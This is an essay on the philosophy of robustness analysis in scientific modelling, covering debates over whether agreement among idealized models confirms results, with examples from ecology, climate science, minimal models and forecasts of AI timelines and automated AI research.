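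The gain in confidence depends on believing the core assumptions more than the simplifying ones. Suppose an economist is 70% sure that Krugman's core assumptions are true of a real economy, and thinks there is a 50% chance that the clustering in the model is an artefact of its iceberg shipping costs. If the two questions are unrelated and nothing else interferes, the economist should be 35% confident that this mechanism produces clustering in that economy. If new derivations with other shipping costs reduce the chance of an artefact to 10%, confidence rises to 63% without any new data. Further derivations can never raise it above 70%, because they don't test whether the core assumptions are true.

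Independence is hard to define here, because whether a result follows from some assumptions is a matter of logic and so seems to have no probability. Kuorikoski and colleagues therefore define it relative to what the modeller knows. Two tractability assumptions are independent if the modeller has no positive reason to think that if one distorts the result in a certain way, the other does too. A modeller who has not thought about the matter may have no such reason, so this condition is rather easy to satisfy.

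### Can a set of false models support anything?

The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober criticized Levins's method in 1993, and much of the later work responds to them. According to Weisberg, they argued that modellers either know that at least one of their models is true, know that all are false, or do not know either way. In the first case, a result that every model implies must be true. In the other two, agreement is no evidence, because it may only reflect something the models have in common. For example, every model in which natural selection is the only force implies that the population is infinitely large, a result that is robust but false of every real population.

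Kuorikoski and colleagues reply that natural selection could not conceivably *cause* a population to be infinite, so robustness analysis was never meant for this kind of result. They also think the three cases leave out the usual one, in which every model is false as a whole but has some true parts. That seems right, and it weakens the objection, but it also means the modeller needs some way to tell which parts are true.

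Orzack and Sober's second argument is that when two models fit the data and share a result, the data have tested that result only if we would have doubted it had the models fitted badly. Kuorikoski and colleagues respond that when data cannot separate two models, the data can test only what the models share, and finding out what that is takes robustness analysis. This gives the method a real use, but the confirmation still comes from the data. Levins, in a reply that Weisberg quotes, denied that he had ever meant to do without observation, which comes in when the modeller chooses the core and again when someone tests its predictions.

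In 1991, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright raised a different problem: rival equations for one relationship cannot all be correct, whereas several instruments can all be sound at once. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012), in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, interpret her early view as requiring one true assumption for everything a model represents. If so, agreement among models with wrong assumptions is irrelevant. They reply that often no such assumption exists. For example, no simple formula is strictly true of how fast foxes catch rabbits, and economists cannot put off their work until they find a strictly true one.

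They wrote that paper in response to Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova, who argued in 2011 that robustness analysis helps scientists discover hypotheses but does not confirm them. One of their two main objections was that modellers only ever replace some of their false assumptions. The result might depend on those that remain, so a robust theorem cannot specify a causal mechanism. In one of Odenbaugh and Alexandrova's examples, a model of how forests change, the modeller checked the assumption that a new tree instantly replaces each dead one, but kept other false assumptions.

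Kuorikoski and colleagues agree that one check is not enough, and say that confidence should grow gradually as a community of modellers tests more of the assumptions. They reject the demand that every false assumption be removed, because by that standard a model with a slightly wrong value for the gravitational constant would not represent gravity at all. This is a good reply to an all-or-nothing standard, but it does not help a reader who has good reason to suspect a particular assumption that nobody has varied.

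The second objection was that models are rarely independent. Modellers in a field learn the same techniques, and they may pick assumptions because those assumptions deliver the expected result. Kuorikoski and colleagues suspect that modellers have the opposite incentive, since a researcher can build a reputation by overturning a rival's result, but they admit they do not know. They share the worry about a common framework and concede that robustness analysis cannot confirm a mechanism if a field never questions its core assumptions. They also accept that robustness is not empirical confirmation, that it makes sense only when the core is reasonably realistic, and that the remaining dispute over the word "confirmation" is largely about terminology. These concessions bring their view closer to Weisberg's than it appeared in the 2010 paper.

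Odenbaugh, in *Robustness Redux*, later posed the problem as a dilemma. When a modeller replaces a worrying idealization, the replacement is either true or another idealization. If it is true, the modeller could have used it and did not need robustness. If it is another idealization, the worry seems to return. The 2022 conference abstract *Robustness and Replication* offers one answer by comparing idealizations to the controlled conditions of an experiment. A laboratory also differs from the world outside it, but repeating the experiment under different controls can show that one set of controls did not cause the result. The comparison removes the second half of the dilemma for whichever idealization the modeller replaced, but not for idealizations that stay in every model, which are like controls that stay in every laboratory.

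More recently, McLoone, Orzack and Sober objected in 2025 that a derivation is a logical truth, so an ideal reasoner would already have been certain of it, and learning it cannot change any probability. Lehtinen accepts this for ideal reasoners but points out that real modellers do learn something when they finish a proof, and proposes two rules for it. If a new combination of assumptions that includes X yields the result, the modeller should become more confident that X matters to the result. If a combination without X yields the result, that confidence should fall, possibly to zero. The second rule is needed because an irrelevant assumption can satisfy the first. For example, the Volterra principle still follows when "the moon is made of green cheese" is added to a predator-prey model, but it also follows without that assumption, so the modeller should not conclude that the assumption matters.

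### Treating a model's output as evidence

Dethier (2022), in *The Unity of Robustness*, thinks the critics are wrong to treat evidence from models as different in kind from evidence from instruments. A radar gun and a good model of gravity can both supply evidence about whether an object that has fallen for one second is moving at about 10 metres per second. A fault in either one lowers the likelihood ratio, and probability theory has no separate rule for evidence that comes from models.

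For two pieces of evidence, Dethier uses a general theorem:

joint likelihood ratio = first ratio × second ratio × S(if true) / S(if false).

Here S measures how much more often the two results occur together than they would if they were independent. It is 1 if they are independent and above 1 if they tend to occur together. S has one value if the hypothesis is true and another if it is false.

The formula reproduces the figure in the earlier table for models that share an assumption with a 20% chance of being unsound. Each yes has a likelihood ratio of 2.3, and multiplying two of these gives 5.4. If the hypothesis is true, S is 1.01, so the answers are almost independent. If it is false, S is 1.79, because the unsound assumption leads both models to the same wrong answer. Dividing 1.01 by 1.79 gives 0.56, and 0.56 × 5.4 is about 3.1.

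So agreement between models can confirm a hypothesis without strict independence. Dethier is right that false assumptions do not rule this out in principle. Astronomers use idealized models of the solar system to date ancient eclipses, and the dates are widely accepted. But astronomers have checked such models against many eclipses. The formula requires an estimate of how often the models would agree if the hypothesis were false, and for models without such a record, that estimate is a judgement about their shared core.

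### From model land to the world

Harris points out that the sentence "the result depends on the core" is ambiguous. It can mean that, in some class of models, every model with the core gives the result. Derivations can establish this if someone specifies the class. It can also mean that the mechanism the core describes causes the effect in the actual world. The argument for robustness analysis starts with the first meaning and ends with the second, and switching between them without further argument assumes what is in dispute.

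Independence was supposed to supply the further argument. In Kuorikoski and colleagues' version, the models' results must be independent once we know whether the result holds in the world. Harris argues that models with a shared core cannot meet this condition. Suppose a biologist knows that poison increases prey in a certain lake but not why. The biologist thinks there is a 40% chance that the core is fertile, meaning that any model containing it has a 90% chance of yielding the Volterra principle. If the core is not fertile, the chance is 20%. Before seeing any results, the biologist gives each model a 48% chance of yielding the principle. After the first model yields it, the probability that the core is fertile rises to 75%, and the probability that the second model will yield the principle rises to 72.5%. The biologist knew the truth about the lake throughout, so the two results are not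 independent given that truth.

Bathroom scales do meet the condition, since someone who already knows their weight learns nothing from one accurate reading about what the next scale will show. Nobody knows in advance what a core will yield. (Lehtinen remarks that this argument relies on the first of the two rules above, since it takes one derivation as a sign that the core matters.)

Harris then tries to repair the argument by assuming that the models are independent given the causal claim that the core produces the result in the world, instead of given the result itself. This is more promising, because someone who already knows that predation produces the Volterra effect will expect any model of predation to show it, so the first model's success should not change their expectations about the second. The repaired argument could then use Fitelson's theorem about independent evidence.

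But the repair fails too, for two reasons. First, models usually share some tractability assumptions as well as the core, so one success still makes the next more likely. The individual-animal models of Weisberg and Reisman may escape this problem because they have so little in common with the equations. Second, even when two models share no tractability assumptions, the success of one can make the success of the other less likely. Suppose the biologist believes that at most one of two feeding rules describes real predators adequately. If the model with the first rule gives the expected result, that is some evidence for the first rule and so against the second. The biologist should then be less confident that the second model will give the result. There is no reason to think that this effect cancels the effect of shared assumptions.

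Harris also questions whether Galilean assumptions are as harmless as the argument requires. In the original equations, predators can eat an unlimited amount. If every model keeps that assumption, the resulting theorem is about predators that do not exist, however many other assumptions the modellers vary.

These arguments defeat the defence of robustness analysis that rests on independence, so defenders can no longer count each agreeing model as another piece of independent evidence. Agreement may still have some value, because dependence between results changes how much they confirm but does not necessarily reduce it to zero, as the formula with S shows. Jonah Schupbach has proposed an account that does not require independence and assesses agreement by which rival explanations it rules out.

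### What varying the simplifications leaves untested

The economist who replaced the iceberg assumption about transport costs learned that the clustering result does not depend on it, so a critic can no longer dismiss the result because goods do not melt. Even Odenbaugh and Alexandrova allow that robustness analysis can remove a worry about a particular idealization. But none of the surviving arguments shows that removing such worries establishes the truth of the models' common core, and the more candid defenders do not claim that it does.

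Lehtinen describes how data can indirectly support a model's result. A model usually has several results, and observers may have checked some of them. Suppose the same core yields both the Volterra principle and a second pattern, and ecologists have observed the second pattern in a lake. If robustness analysis shows that neither result depends on the false auxiliary assumptions, the observation supports the core and, through it, the principle.

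The same division applies to a timeline model. Suppose that several forecasters assume that a milestone needs 1,000 times today's effective compute and that effective compute grows fourfold every year. They use differently shaped curves to describe their uncertainty, but all their medians are about five years. This agreement removes the worry that the date depends on the shape of the curve. But if effective compute only doubles every year, the medians should all have been about ten years, and the forecasts would have agreed just as closely.

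## Agreement that rules out rival explanations

The forecasters who all got about five years could rule out the curve's shape as the reason they agreed, but not the growth rate they all assumed. Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018) bases a general account of robustness on eliminations like this. On this account, a new result supports a hypothesis if that result would probably have been different if a rival explanation of the earlier results were true. The experiments or models can be nearly identical, as long as they differ in the respect that the rival explanation depends on.

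### From pollen to the Sphinx

In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown looked through a microscope at pollen in water and saw the particles jittering. Brown ruled out currents and evaporation, then suspected the unusual size and shape of this plant's pollen. But the pollen of other plants moved too. To test whether the cause was something in living matter, Brown tried powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, and they also moved. Later physicists changed the liquid, the container and the lighting, and the motion persisted. In 1905 Einstein explained that molecules in the liquid were colliding with the particles, and the physicist Jean Perrin cited all these experiments as evidence that the cause lay inside the liquid.

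These experiments are far from independent, since anyone who has seen one kind of pollen move will expect the next kind to move. They are not conditionally independent either. Even if a vital force in living matter, rather than molecules, caused the motion, seeing it in one pollen would still make it more probable in another. Schupbach concludes that independence cannot explain why the experiments were valuable, and proposes five conditions instead. Here is how they apply to the switch from pollen to stone.

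1. Earlier experiments have produced the result. Brown had seen pollen move in water.
2. The favoured hypothesis explains those results, but so does a rival. Colliding molecules would make pollen move, and so would a vital force.
3. The two explanations compete. Some competitors contradict each other. Molecules and a vital force could both be at work, but once a physicist accepts one of them, the moving pollen gives no further reason to accept the other.
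4. A new experiment can tell them apart. Molecules would almost certainly move powdered stone, and a vital force almost certainly would not.
5. Someone runs the experiment and gets the result. The stone moved.

To make "explains" precise, Schupbach uses a measure of how strongly a hypothesis H explains a result E:

(P(H given E) − P(H given not-E)) / (P(H given E) + P(H given not-E)).

The measure is positive when H makes E more probable and equals 1 when H makes E certain. The fourth condition requires it to be close to 1 both for molecules as an explanation of why stone moves and for the vital force as an explanation of why stone stays still.

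Suppose that after watching several pollens move, a physicist gives molecules a probability of 30%, a vital force 50% and some other cause 20%, and assumes that exactly one of these is the explanation. Seeing another pollen move would change nothing, since all three predict it. Seeing stone particles move would eliminate the vital force, and its 50% would go to the remaining explanations. If the other causes would also have moved the stone, molecules rise to 60%. If there was only an even chance that they would have, molecules rise to 75%. In general, eliminating a rival that had probability p multiplies the probability of the favoured hypothesis by at least 1/(1 − p). Eliminating a rival that nobody took seriously therefore achieves almost nothing. If p were 2%, the guaranteed rise for molecules would be only from 30% to 30.6%.

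The same reasoning explains why extra models helped so little when they might all share an unsound assumption about spending, because another model's agreement could never reveal the flaw.

Lehtinen objects that modellers who seriously suspect a simplification produces their result cannot also be almost certain of getting the result without it, as the fourth condition requires. The condition therefore seems to hold only when the change to the model was trivial. But the condition requires near-certainty only on the assumption that the favoured hypothesis is true. The physicist can be almost sure that stone will move if molecules are the cause and still be quite unsure whether it will move. The objection is stronger when the simplification could affect the result even if the favoured hypothesis is true. Confirmation doesn't need near-certainty, though. If stone moves with probability 80% under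 molecules, 20% under a vital force and 50% under another cause, seeing it move still raises the probability of molecules from 30% to 55%.

### Varying the grid and the clouds

*Robustness*, a chapter of Winsberg's *Philosophy and Climate Science* (2018), extends the account to climate models. Its example, which Harris (2025) quotes and criticizes in *Robustness Reexamined*, concerns climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. A simulation gives a value above 2 °C. The true value may be above 2 °C, or the result may be an artefact of dividing the atmosphere into cells that are too large. The natural check is to halve the size of the cells, and then halve it again. If the value stays above 2 °C, the coarse grid becomes a much less likely explanation.

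The result might also come from how the simulation handles clouds. Clouds are too small for a grid with cells 50 to 100 kilometres wide, so modellers estimate their effect from larger-scale quantities, using a formula that other modellers may dispute. Winsberg suggests trying a rival formula, and leaves scientists to judge how many formulas are enough. Evidence can also come from outside models. Winsberg's *Rebooting Robustness in Climate Science* applies the same reasoning to simulations combined with real-world data.

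Ryan O'Loughlin, another philosopher of climate science, replied in 2021 that actual climate models differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to say which rival explanation their agreement eliminates. But this makes disagreement harder to interpret than agreement. Two models might differ in ten ways, including their cloud formulas. If they give different answers, any of the ten differences could be responsible. If they give the same answer, it probably did not come from the first model's cloud formula, unless one of the other nine differences happened to cancel the effect of changing that formula.

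### Why the world alone does not explain a model's answer

Harris thinks this argument does not extend to models because the truth of a conclusion does not by itself explain why models reach it. Water molecules push the pollen that Brown saw, but the sensitivity of the actual climate does not act on anything inside a simulation. To explain why a simulation gives a value above 2 °C, one must add that it is adequate, meaning reliable enough to show whether the true value is above 2 °C. Schupbach recognized part of this, noting that the Volterra principle explains a model's behaviour only together with the hypothesis that the model is accurate.

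Harris also requires that the models be adequate for a reason other than luck. A model might assume that the liver processes a drug when the kidneys do, and still predict the right concentration in the blood. Unless there is some reason to think the organ doesn't matter, that success is a coincidence. The claim that the prediction is true and the claim that the model happened to get it right are then unrelated, so support for one does not carry over to the other.

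The favoured explanation in Winsberg's example therefore becomes "sensitivity is above 2 °C, and both simulations are adequate for a reason other than luck". A rival explanation might be "the first simulation gives this result only because of its cloud formula". Harris argues that no modeller can have both explanations available when the cloud formulas contradict each other. If the modeller thinks the difference between the formulas matters, at most one simulation can be adequate without luck, so the favoured explanation has probability zero. If the modeller thinks it doesn't matter, the simulations must give the same result, and no rival can predict that they will differ.

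### Two rooms of witnesses

Harris illustrates these two situations with a murder investigation. In Room A, at most one person saw the crime, and anyone else can only guess or lie. In Room B, either everyone saw it or nobody did, and either way they have all agreed to give the same answer. In both rooms, everyone the investigator questions names suspect 1.

Suppose there are four equally likely suspects and five people in each room. People who saw nothing choose a name at random, but in Room B one random name is chosen for the whole group. The table gives the probability that suspect 1 is guilty.

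| People who have named suspect 1 | Room A, exactly one witness | Room A, 50% chance of one witness | Room B, 50% chance that all five saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 40% | 32.5% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 55% | 40% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 70% | 47.5% | 62.5% |
| 4 | 85% | 55% | 62.5% |
| 5 | 100% | 62.5% | 62.5% |

The investigator learns nothing more after the first answer in Room B, but every answer helps in Room A. With exactly one witness in Room A, there is a 40% chance that the witness is among the first two people. If so, suspect 1 is guilty. If not, both answers were guesses, and the probability that suspect 1 is guilty is still 25%. Combining the two cases gives a 55% probability of guilt. By the fifth answer, the investigator has certainly heard from the witness.

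So agreement in Room A is valuable even though most of it is a coincidence. Four people who knew nothing happened to choose the name that the witness gave, and no single fact explains why all five agree. On Schupbach's account, we look for a hypothesis that explains all the answers. The obvious one is that everybody saw suspect 1 do it, but the investigator already knows that this is false. "Suspect 1 is guilty" does not meet the fourth condition by itself either. After one person has named suspect 1, the probability that the second does too is 34% if suspect 1 is guilty and 19% if not, far from the required 1 and 0.

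But 34% to 19% is still a likelihood ratio of 1.8, which raises the probability from 40% to 55%. If Schupbach's fourth condition required only that the new result be more probable under the favoured hypothesis, as the reply to Lehtinen suggested, Room A would meet it. Explanation would then have no special role, and the account would reduce to the ordinary likelihood ratio. Harris, who holds that in such cases it matters that the models agree and not why they do, would probably not object.

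Harris suggests that agreement among models might work as it does in Room A. As more models agree, it becomes more likely that at least one of them is adequate and that the shared answer is therefore right. This depends on the chance that any adequate model is in the group. If there is only a 50% chance that anyone in Room A saw the crime, five matching answers should leave the investigator 62.5% confident, not 100%. The inference also requires that nobody copied anyone else and that the models vary in the right respects. Climate scientists have measured how similar their models are, but Harris points out that two models can be alike overall and still differ on clouds, where the real uncertainty lies.

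### Not knowing which room it is

Modellers often don't know whether the difference between two formulas matters. Harris compares them to investigators who don't know which room they are in, and argues that because Schupbach's account fails in each room, it also fails for these modellers.

That step does not follow. Suppose the investigator is equally likely to be in Room A, which has exactly one witness, or Room B, where there is a 50% chance that everyone saw the crime. The favoured explanation of the first answer is that this is Room B, everyone saw the crime and suspect 1 did it. A rival explanation is that this is Room A and the first person guessed. Each explanation is possible in only one room, but the investigator doesn't know which room this is and has to consider both. A second answer can help distinguish them, because it is certain to match the first under the favoured explanation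 but has only a 25% chance of matching under the rival. If it matches, the probability of the favoured explanation rises from 25% to 40%, the probability of the rival falls from 40% to 16%, and the probability that suspect 1 is guilty rises from 51% to 61%.

The gain depends on Room B being a good source. If nobody in Room B could have seen the crime, a second matching answer would lower the probability of guilt from 32.5% to 31%, because it would make it more likely that the answers came from Room B.

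Before Harris's paper, Dethier had argued that contradictory assumptions need not lead to contradictory results, and that two models with different false assumptions can both be reliable. This argument offers a reply to the other parts of the dilemma. Harris can accept it for models whose differences don't matter, but wrongly infers that such models must succeed or fail together. Suppose one builder treats a pond as a circle, another treats it as a 20-sided polygon, and both conclude that 400 metres of fence will go round it. The pond is neither shape, but both models may be good enough, and not by luck. The circle would have failed if the pond were long and narrow, and the polygon if the shore had many small coves. Because either could have failed alone, their agreement is informative. The argument still doesn't meet Harris's demand for a reason to think the models are adequate.

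### Which rival would this model have exposed?

For AI timelines, Schupbach's account suggests testing a rival explanation of the first model's date by asking what date the second model would have given if that explanation were true. If it would have given the same date, the agreement does not count against the rival explanation.

The hypotheses about dates have to exclude each other. Dethier shows why in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, using ranges of climate sensitivity. If every model gives a value between 1.5 and 4.5 °C, their agreement can support that range over values outside it, but is not a reliable reason to prefer it to an overlapping range such as 2 to 5 °C. Similarly, forecasts of 2029, 2030 and 2030 may support a date by the end of 2032 over a later one, but their agreement does not favour 2028–2032 over 2027–2031, since all three dates fall in both ranges.

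In an invented example, a forecaster builds a model at the end of 2026. She finds that the time horizon of AI systems has been doubling every six months, assumes this will continue, and judges that a milestone needs eight more doublings. Her model therefore predicts the milestone for the end of 2030. A critic offers the rival explanation that this date is an artefact of the assumed growth curve.

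A second forecaster fits the same record with a curve that lets the doubling time change. The fitted doubling time is steady, and the model forecasts late 2030. If the record had shown each doubling taking 15% longer than the one before, eight more would have taken almost seven years, and the forecast would have been late 2033. If each had taken 15% less time, the forecast would have been mid-2029.

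Suppose a reader gives the critic's explanation a probability of 40%, the date being wrong for some other reason 30%, such as the milestone needing more than eight doublings, and the date being about right 30%. The reader also thinks the flexible model has a 20% chance of landing near 2030 if the critic is right, and an 80% chance otherwise. If the model does land near 2030, the probability of the critic's explanation falls to 14%. The probability that the date is about right rises to 43%, but so does the probability that it is wrong for some other reason, because the flexible curve could not have exposed a mistake about the number of doublings.

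It also could not have exposed an error in the record itself. Astronomers accepted a similar limit with the first image of a black hole, released in 2019. *Robustness and the Event Horizon Telescope* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2024) explains that the image came from eight radio telescopes working together, and that no comparable array existed to repeat the observation. The astronomers instead ran the data through several analysis methods. The agreement made it less likely that one method had created the image, but all the methods could have reproduced a fault in the data they shared. Doboszewski and Elder think this strategy is most useful where researchers have no established results to check a method against, which is also the position of someone forecasting a milestone that has never occurred.

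A third forecaster's model looks much less like the first. It uses effective compute, which has been growing tenfold a year. Over the same period, each tenfold increase went with a fourfold increase in the time horizon. Eight doublings are a 256-fold increase, or four fourfold increases, so reaching the milestone requires four more tenfold increases in effective compute. At the recent rate, those take four years, which puts the milestone at the end of 2030.

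This model's builder fitted it to the same record and again assumed steady growth, so it would have matched the first model whether or not that assumption was sound. The two models are in Room B, and their agreement leaves the probability of the critic's explanation at 40%. The flexible curve has far more in common with the first model, but it could have disagreed with it.

To test the assumption with the compute model, its builder would have to replace the steady tenfold growth with a separate forecast based on company budgets, chip production and research into better algorithms. If that forecast showed effective compute slowing to fourfold growth a year, the milestone would move to the middle of 2033. If the new version still gave 2030, that would count against the critic, because it could have given a later date.

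## Minimal models and when details do not matter

Each forecaster in that example tested one assumption and left the others unchanged, so a critic can always name another detail that nobody has varied. A proof that a class of details cannot affect the result would answer the critic better than any number of extra models. Physicists have such proofs for some patterns and use them to justify minimal models, which leave out nearly all detail.

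In *Minimal Model Explanations*, Batterman and Rice (2014) argue that a minimal model can explain how a real system behaves even if it barely resembles that system. They think the explanation comes from showing that many different systems behave alike on a large scale because the details that distinguish them are irrelevant. On most accounts, by contrast, a model explains because it shares the right features with the real system, such as the causes of its behavior.

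### A fluid made of hopping particles

Their main example is the lattice gas automaton, a computer model in which identical particles move along the lines of a hexagonal grid. At each time step, every particle moves to the next point in its direction of travel. Where particles meet, a rule gives them new directions without changing their number or total momentum. For instance, two particles that meet head-on might leave in opposite directions along another line of the grid.

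When a physicist averages over large patches of the grid, the particles flow like a real fluid, even though no real fluid looks like this model. In a straight channel, their momentum follows the same parabola as slow, smooth flow through a pipe. It is zero at the walls, greatest in the middle, and three-quarters of the maximum halfway between.

The flow depends on three features the grid shares with real fluids. Particles affect only their neighbours (locality), collisions preserve the number of particles and their total momentum (conservation), and the system looks the same from enough directions (symmetry). The shape of the grid therefore matters. An earlier lattice gas did not flow like a real fluid because its square grid had too little symmetry.

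Physicists use a method called renormalization to show that other details don't matter. They replace each small block of the system with its average, rescale the result and repeat, removing some fine detail each round. Systems that approach the same end state, known as a fixed point, belong to the same universality class and share their large-scale behaviour.

Coins and dice give a simple example of this. Suppose we score a coin toss +1 or −1 and a die roll from 1 to 6. In each round, we add each one's results in pairs and rescale the sums so that their spread stays the same. Excess kurtosis, one measure of how far a distribution's shape departs from a bell curve, starts at −2 for the coin and −1.27 for the die. It halves with every round, so after five rounds it is −0.06 for the coin and −0.04 for the die. Both are approaching the same bell-curve shape, as would any other source of independent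 results with a finite spread, so there is no need to test each source separately.

Batterman and Rice think that someone who explains a pattern with a minimal model must show that the model and its target belong to one such class. This means explaining why the pattern requires the shared features, why it doesn't require the remaining details, and why such different systems share those features.

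A proof that covers the whole class removes Wimsatt's worry about unrepresentative samples of models. Further models from the class then add no evidence, whether or not they are independent. The remaining uncertainty is whether the target belongs to the class.

### Lange's objections

*Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* defends Batterman and Rice against three objections that the philosopher Marc Lange raised in 2015. One objection is that if a lattice gas explains water because both belong to the same class, then water should explain the lattice gas equally well, yet scientists never explain a simple model by pointing to a messy real system. The paper replies that neither explains the other. Batterman and Rice want to explain why so many different fluids flow alike, and their explanation is the proof that the differences are irrelevant.

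Lange also asked why an explanation has to answer all three questions. A physicist can explain a flow by citing a symmetry without knowing why the symmetry holds. The defence is that without the answers, the likeness between the grid and the water might be a coincidence. This is convincing for the question about irrelevant details, but less convincing for the question of why different fluids have the same symmetry, because someone using the model needs to know only that they do.

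Lange's other objection is that approaching the same fixed point is itself a common feature, so Batterman and Rice end up with the kind of account they reject. He may be right, but it makes little difference to a modeller. *Universality and Modeling Limiting Behaviors* addresses when a modeller may use an idealized model to explain something, and leaves aside what an explanation is. It requires the model and the target to belong to the same universality class, which a modeller has to show whether or not Lange is right. Physicists can show this for materials near a critical point, where, for example, the difference between liquid and gas disappears. Such materials are the paradigm case in Batterman's *Universality and RG Explanations* (2017). People who model cities or companies rarely have a comparable way to show it.

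### What a checkerboard can show about cities

Some philosophers think a minimal model can be informative even if nobody has connected it to a real system. Their favourite example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, first published in 1969. Two groups of people live on a checkerboard with some empty squares. Suppose each person wants at least three of their eight neighbours to be from their own group, and moves to an empty square if there are fewer.

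These people are content to be in a local minority. If someone filled the whole board at random with equal numbers from each group, only about 14% of people away from the edges would be dissatisfied. But when someone moves away, their neighbours from the same group lose a neighbour like themselves, and some of them then want to move too. When the moves stop, the board usually has large clusters of each group and is far more segregated than anyone required.

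What this means for a real city depends on what minimal models are for. In 2007 Weisberg used the term "minimalist idealization" for building a model with only the core causal factors behind a phenomenon. On that view, the checkerboard explains a city's segregation only if mild preferences are one of its core causes.

Till Grüne-Yanoff, a philosopher of economics, made a more modest claim for minimal models in 2009. Suppose a reader believes that segregation is impossible without strong prejudice. If the checkerboard describes a credible possibility, it is a counterexample that should make the reader less confident in that belief. The reader has learned something about what could cause segregation, but not what caused it in any actual city. Grüne-Yanoff counts this as learning because the model justifies a change in confidence, whereas merely suggesting a new hypothesis would not be enough.

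Fumagalli (2016), in *Why We Cannot Learn from Minimal Models*, objects that defenders of this view never say which properties of a minimal model make learning possible. Grüne-Yanoff's minimal models have no similarity to any real system. A broader definition would also include models that nobody has yet shown to be similar to the world, but Fumagalli thinks this would make the claim trivial. Fumagalli's earlier paper, *No Learning from Minimal Models* (2015), concludes that we can learn about real systems from these models only if we add information or assumptions about those systems.

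In Schelling's case, the added information can be modest. The checkerboard counts against the belief about strong prejudice only if real people can have mild preferences and act on them by moving, which few would deny. Fumagalli is right that the model needs this premise, but Grüne-Yanoff's conclusion holds with it. Fumagalli acknowledges that the criticism does not directly apply to Batterman and Rice, because they allow minimal models to have some link to the world.

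Casini, in *Not-so-minimal Models*, uses two computer models of asset prices to defend the more ambitious view that a minimal model can explain what actually happens in an economy, provided that its results are valid outside the model. Veit thinks critics such as Fumagalli are wrong to judge models one at a time, because scientists rely on sets of them.

A set of models can strengthen a claim about what is possible. In 2007 Romans Pancs and Nicolaas Vriend found that segregation can emerge in a model even when everyone prefers a perfectly mixed neighbourhood. But a hundred such models would not explain why a particular city is segregated, which requires evidence about who moved and why.

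### AI that improves AI software

Forecasters use a similarly simple model to ask what happens if AI systems take over the research that improves AI. Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can run. Let E be cumulative research effort, which is all the research done so far. Each time E doubles, software doubles r times. In units where both start at 1,

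A = E^r.

Once AI systems do all the research, effort accumulates in proportion to the number of AI researchers:

dE/dt = kA,

where k is a constant. The growth rate of software is r times the growth rate of E, or rkA/E. Since E = A^(1/r), this gives

growth rate of software = rk × A^(1 − 1/r).

As software improves, the growth rate rises if r is above 1 (a positive exponent), falls if r is below 1 (a negative exponent), and stays constant if r is exactly 1.

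The model describes a race between a growing workforce and increasingly difficult research. Each software doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before, but the workforce has also doubled, so it takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long. With r at 1.5, each doubling needs 1.59 times the effort and takes 0.79 times as long. With r at 0.75, each needs 2.52 times the effort and takes 1.26 times as long. Suppose that the first doubling takes six months:

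| Software doubling | r = 0.75 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 4th | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 7th | 24 months | 6 months | 1.5 months |
| 10th | 48 months | 6 months | 0.75 months |
| Total for ten doublings | 17.5 years | 5 years | 2.2 years |

With r at 0.75, software never stops improving, but progress becomes very slow. With r at 1.5, the equations allow an unlimited number of doublings within about 29 months, which is absurd. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill trace a similar absurdity to the lack of a limit on how much research can happen at once. They point out that even infinitely many researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish.

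The model does give a counterexample to the claim that progress can't accelerate if ideas keep getting harder to find. Ideas get harder to find in every column of the table.

### How far the threshold depends on the details

Other versions of the model also have a threshold. In Ho and Whitfill's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, the parameter λ measures how strongly extra effort raises the pace of research, and it is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. A second parameter, β, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. After full automation, the growth rate of software is proportional to A^(λ − β), so growth accelerates if λ/β is above 1.

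*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds research tasks that only humans can do. Better software then raises research capacity both by increasing effective compute and by reducing the share of tasks that need a human. In the long run, the weaker effect limits growth. Suppose λ is 0.8, β is 0.5, and a 1% improvement in software raises effective compute by 1% but relaxes the human constraint by only 0.5%. The ratio that must exceed 1 for an explosion is then 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.8, so growth slows. A model without human-only tasks would give 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 and predict an explosion.

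These versions all have their threshold at 1 because modellers define r so that it falls there. The more substantial result is that growth accelerates if research capacity rises faster than research difficulty. Simple algebra shows that this holds in any model where both rise as fixed powers of the software level, so we don't need to count how many variants agree. But the variants differ in what they include in r, and this can put the same company on either side of the threshold, as the last example shows.

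### Estimates of r

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed at these levels after full automation, and nothing else limited progress, progress would become ten times faster within about 1.5 years. Full automation is still some way off. They cite a report from the AI company Anthropic that AI systems completed 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March.

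Two of the co-authors, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, had already argued in 2025 that automated research could overcome diminishing returns. But the figures of 1.2 to 1.9 that appear in both places come from Ho and Whitfill, so they are only one set of estimates.

Ho and Whitfill produced an estimate each for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models by comparing the rate of software progress with the number of published papers. The central estimates are all above 1, but the uncertainty is large enough to include values below 1. Agreement between the three fields is weak evidence because the estimates share a method. They all rely on counting papers, which misses ideas from other fields, such as a technique from computer vision that language models now commonly use. They also all assume that software improved at a constant rate.

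A second method measures effort by OpenAI's computing and staff. From late 2022, the company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while language models became about three times as efficient each year in their use of training compute. The natural logarithms of these figures are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1. Ho and Whitfill give compute a weight of 0.67, based on its share of research spending, so total inputs grew at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15. That puts r at 1.1/1.15, or about 0.96.

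This figure is also uncertain. OpenAI's researchers use ideas from universities, where effort has probably grown more slowly, and including that effort would raise r. Still, using a second method could have revealed that the first result depended on counting papers, whereas applying the first method to a fourth field could not. The difference between 0.96 and 1.2 is small compared with the uncertainty, but the two figures are on opposite sides of the threshold.

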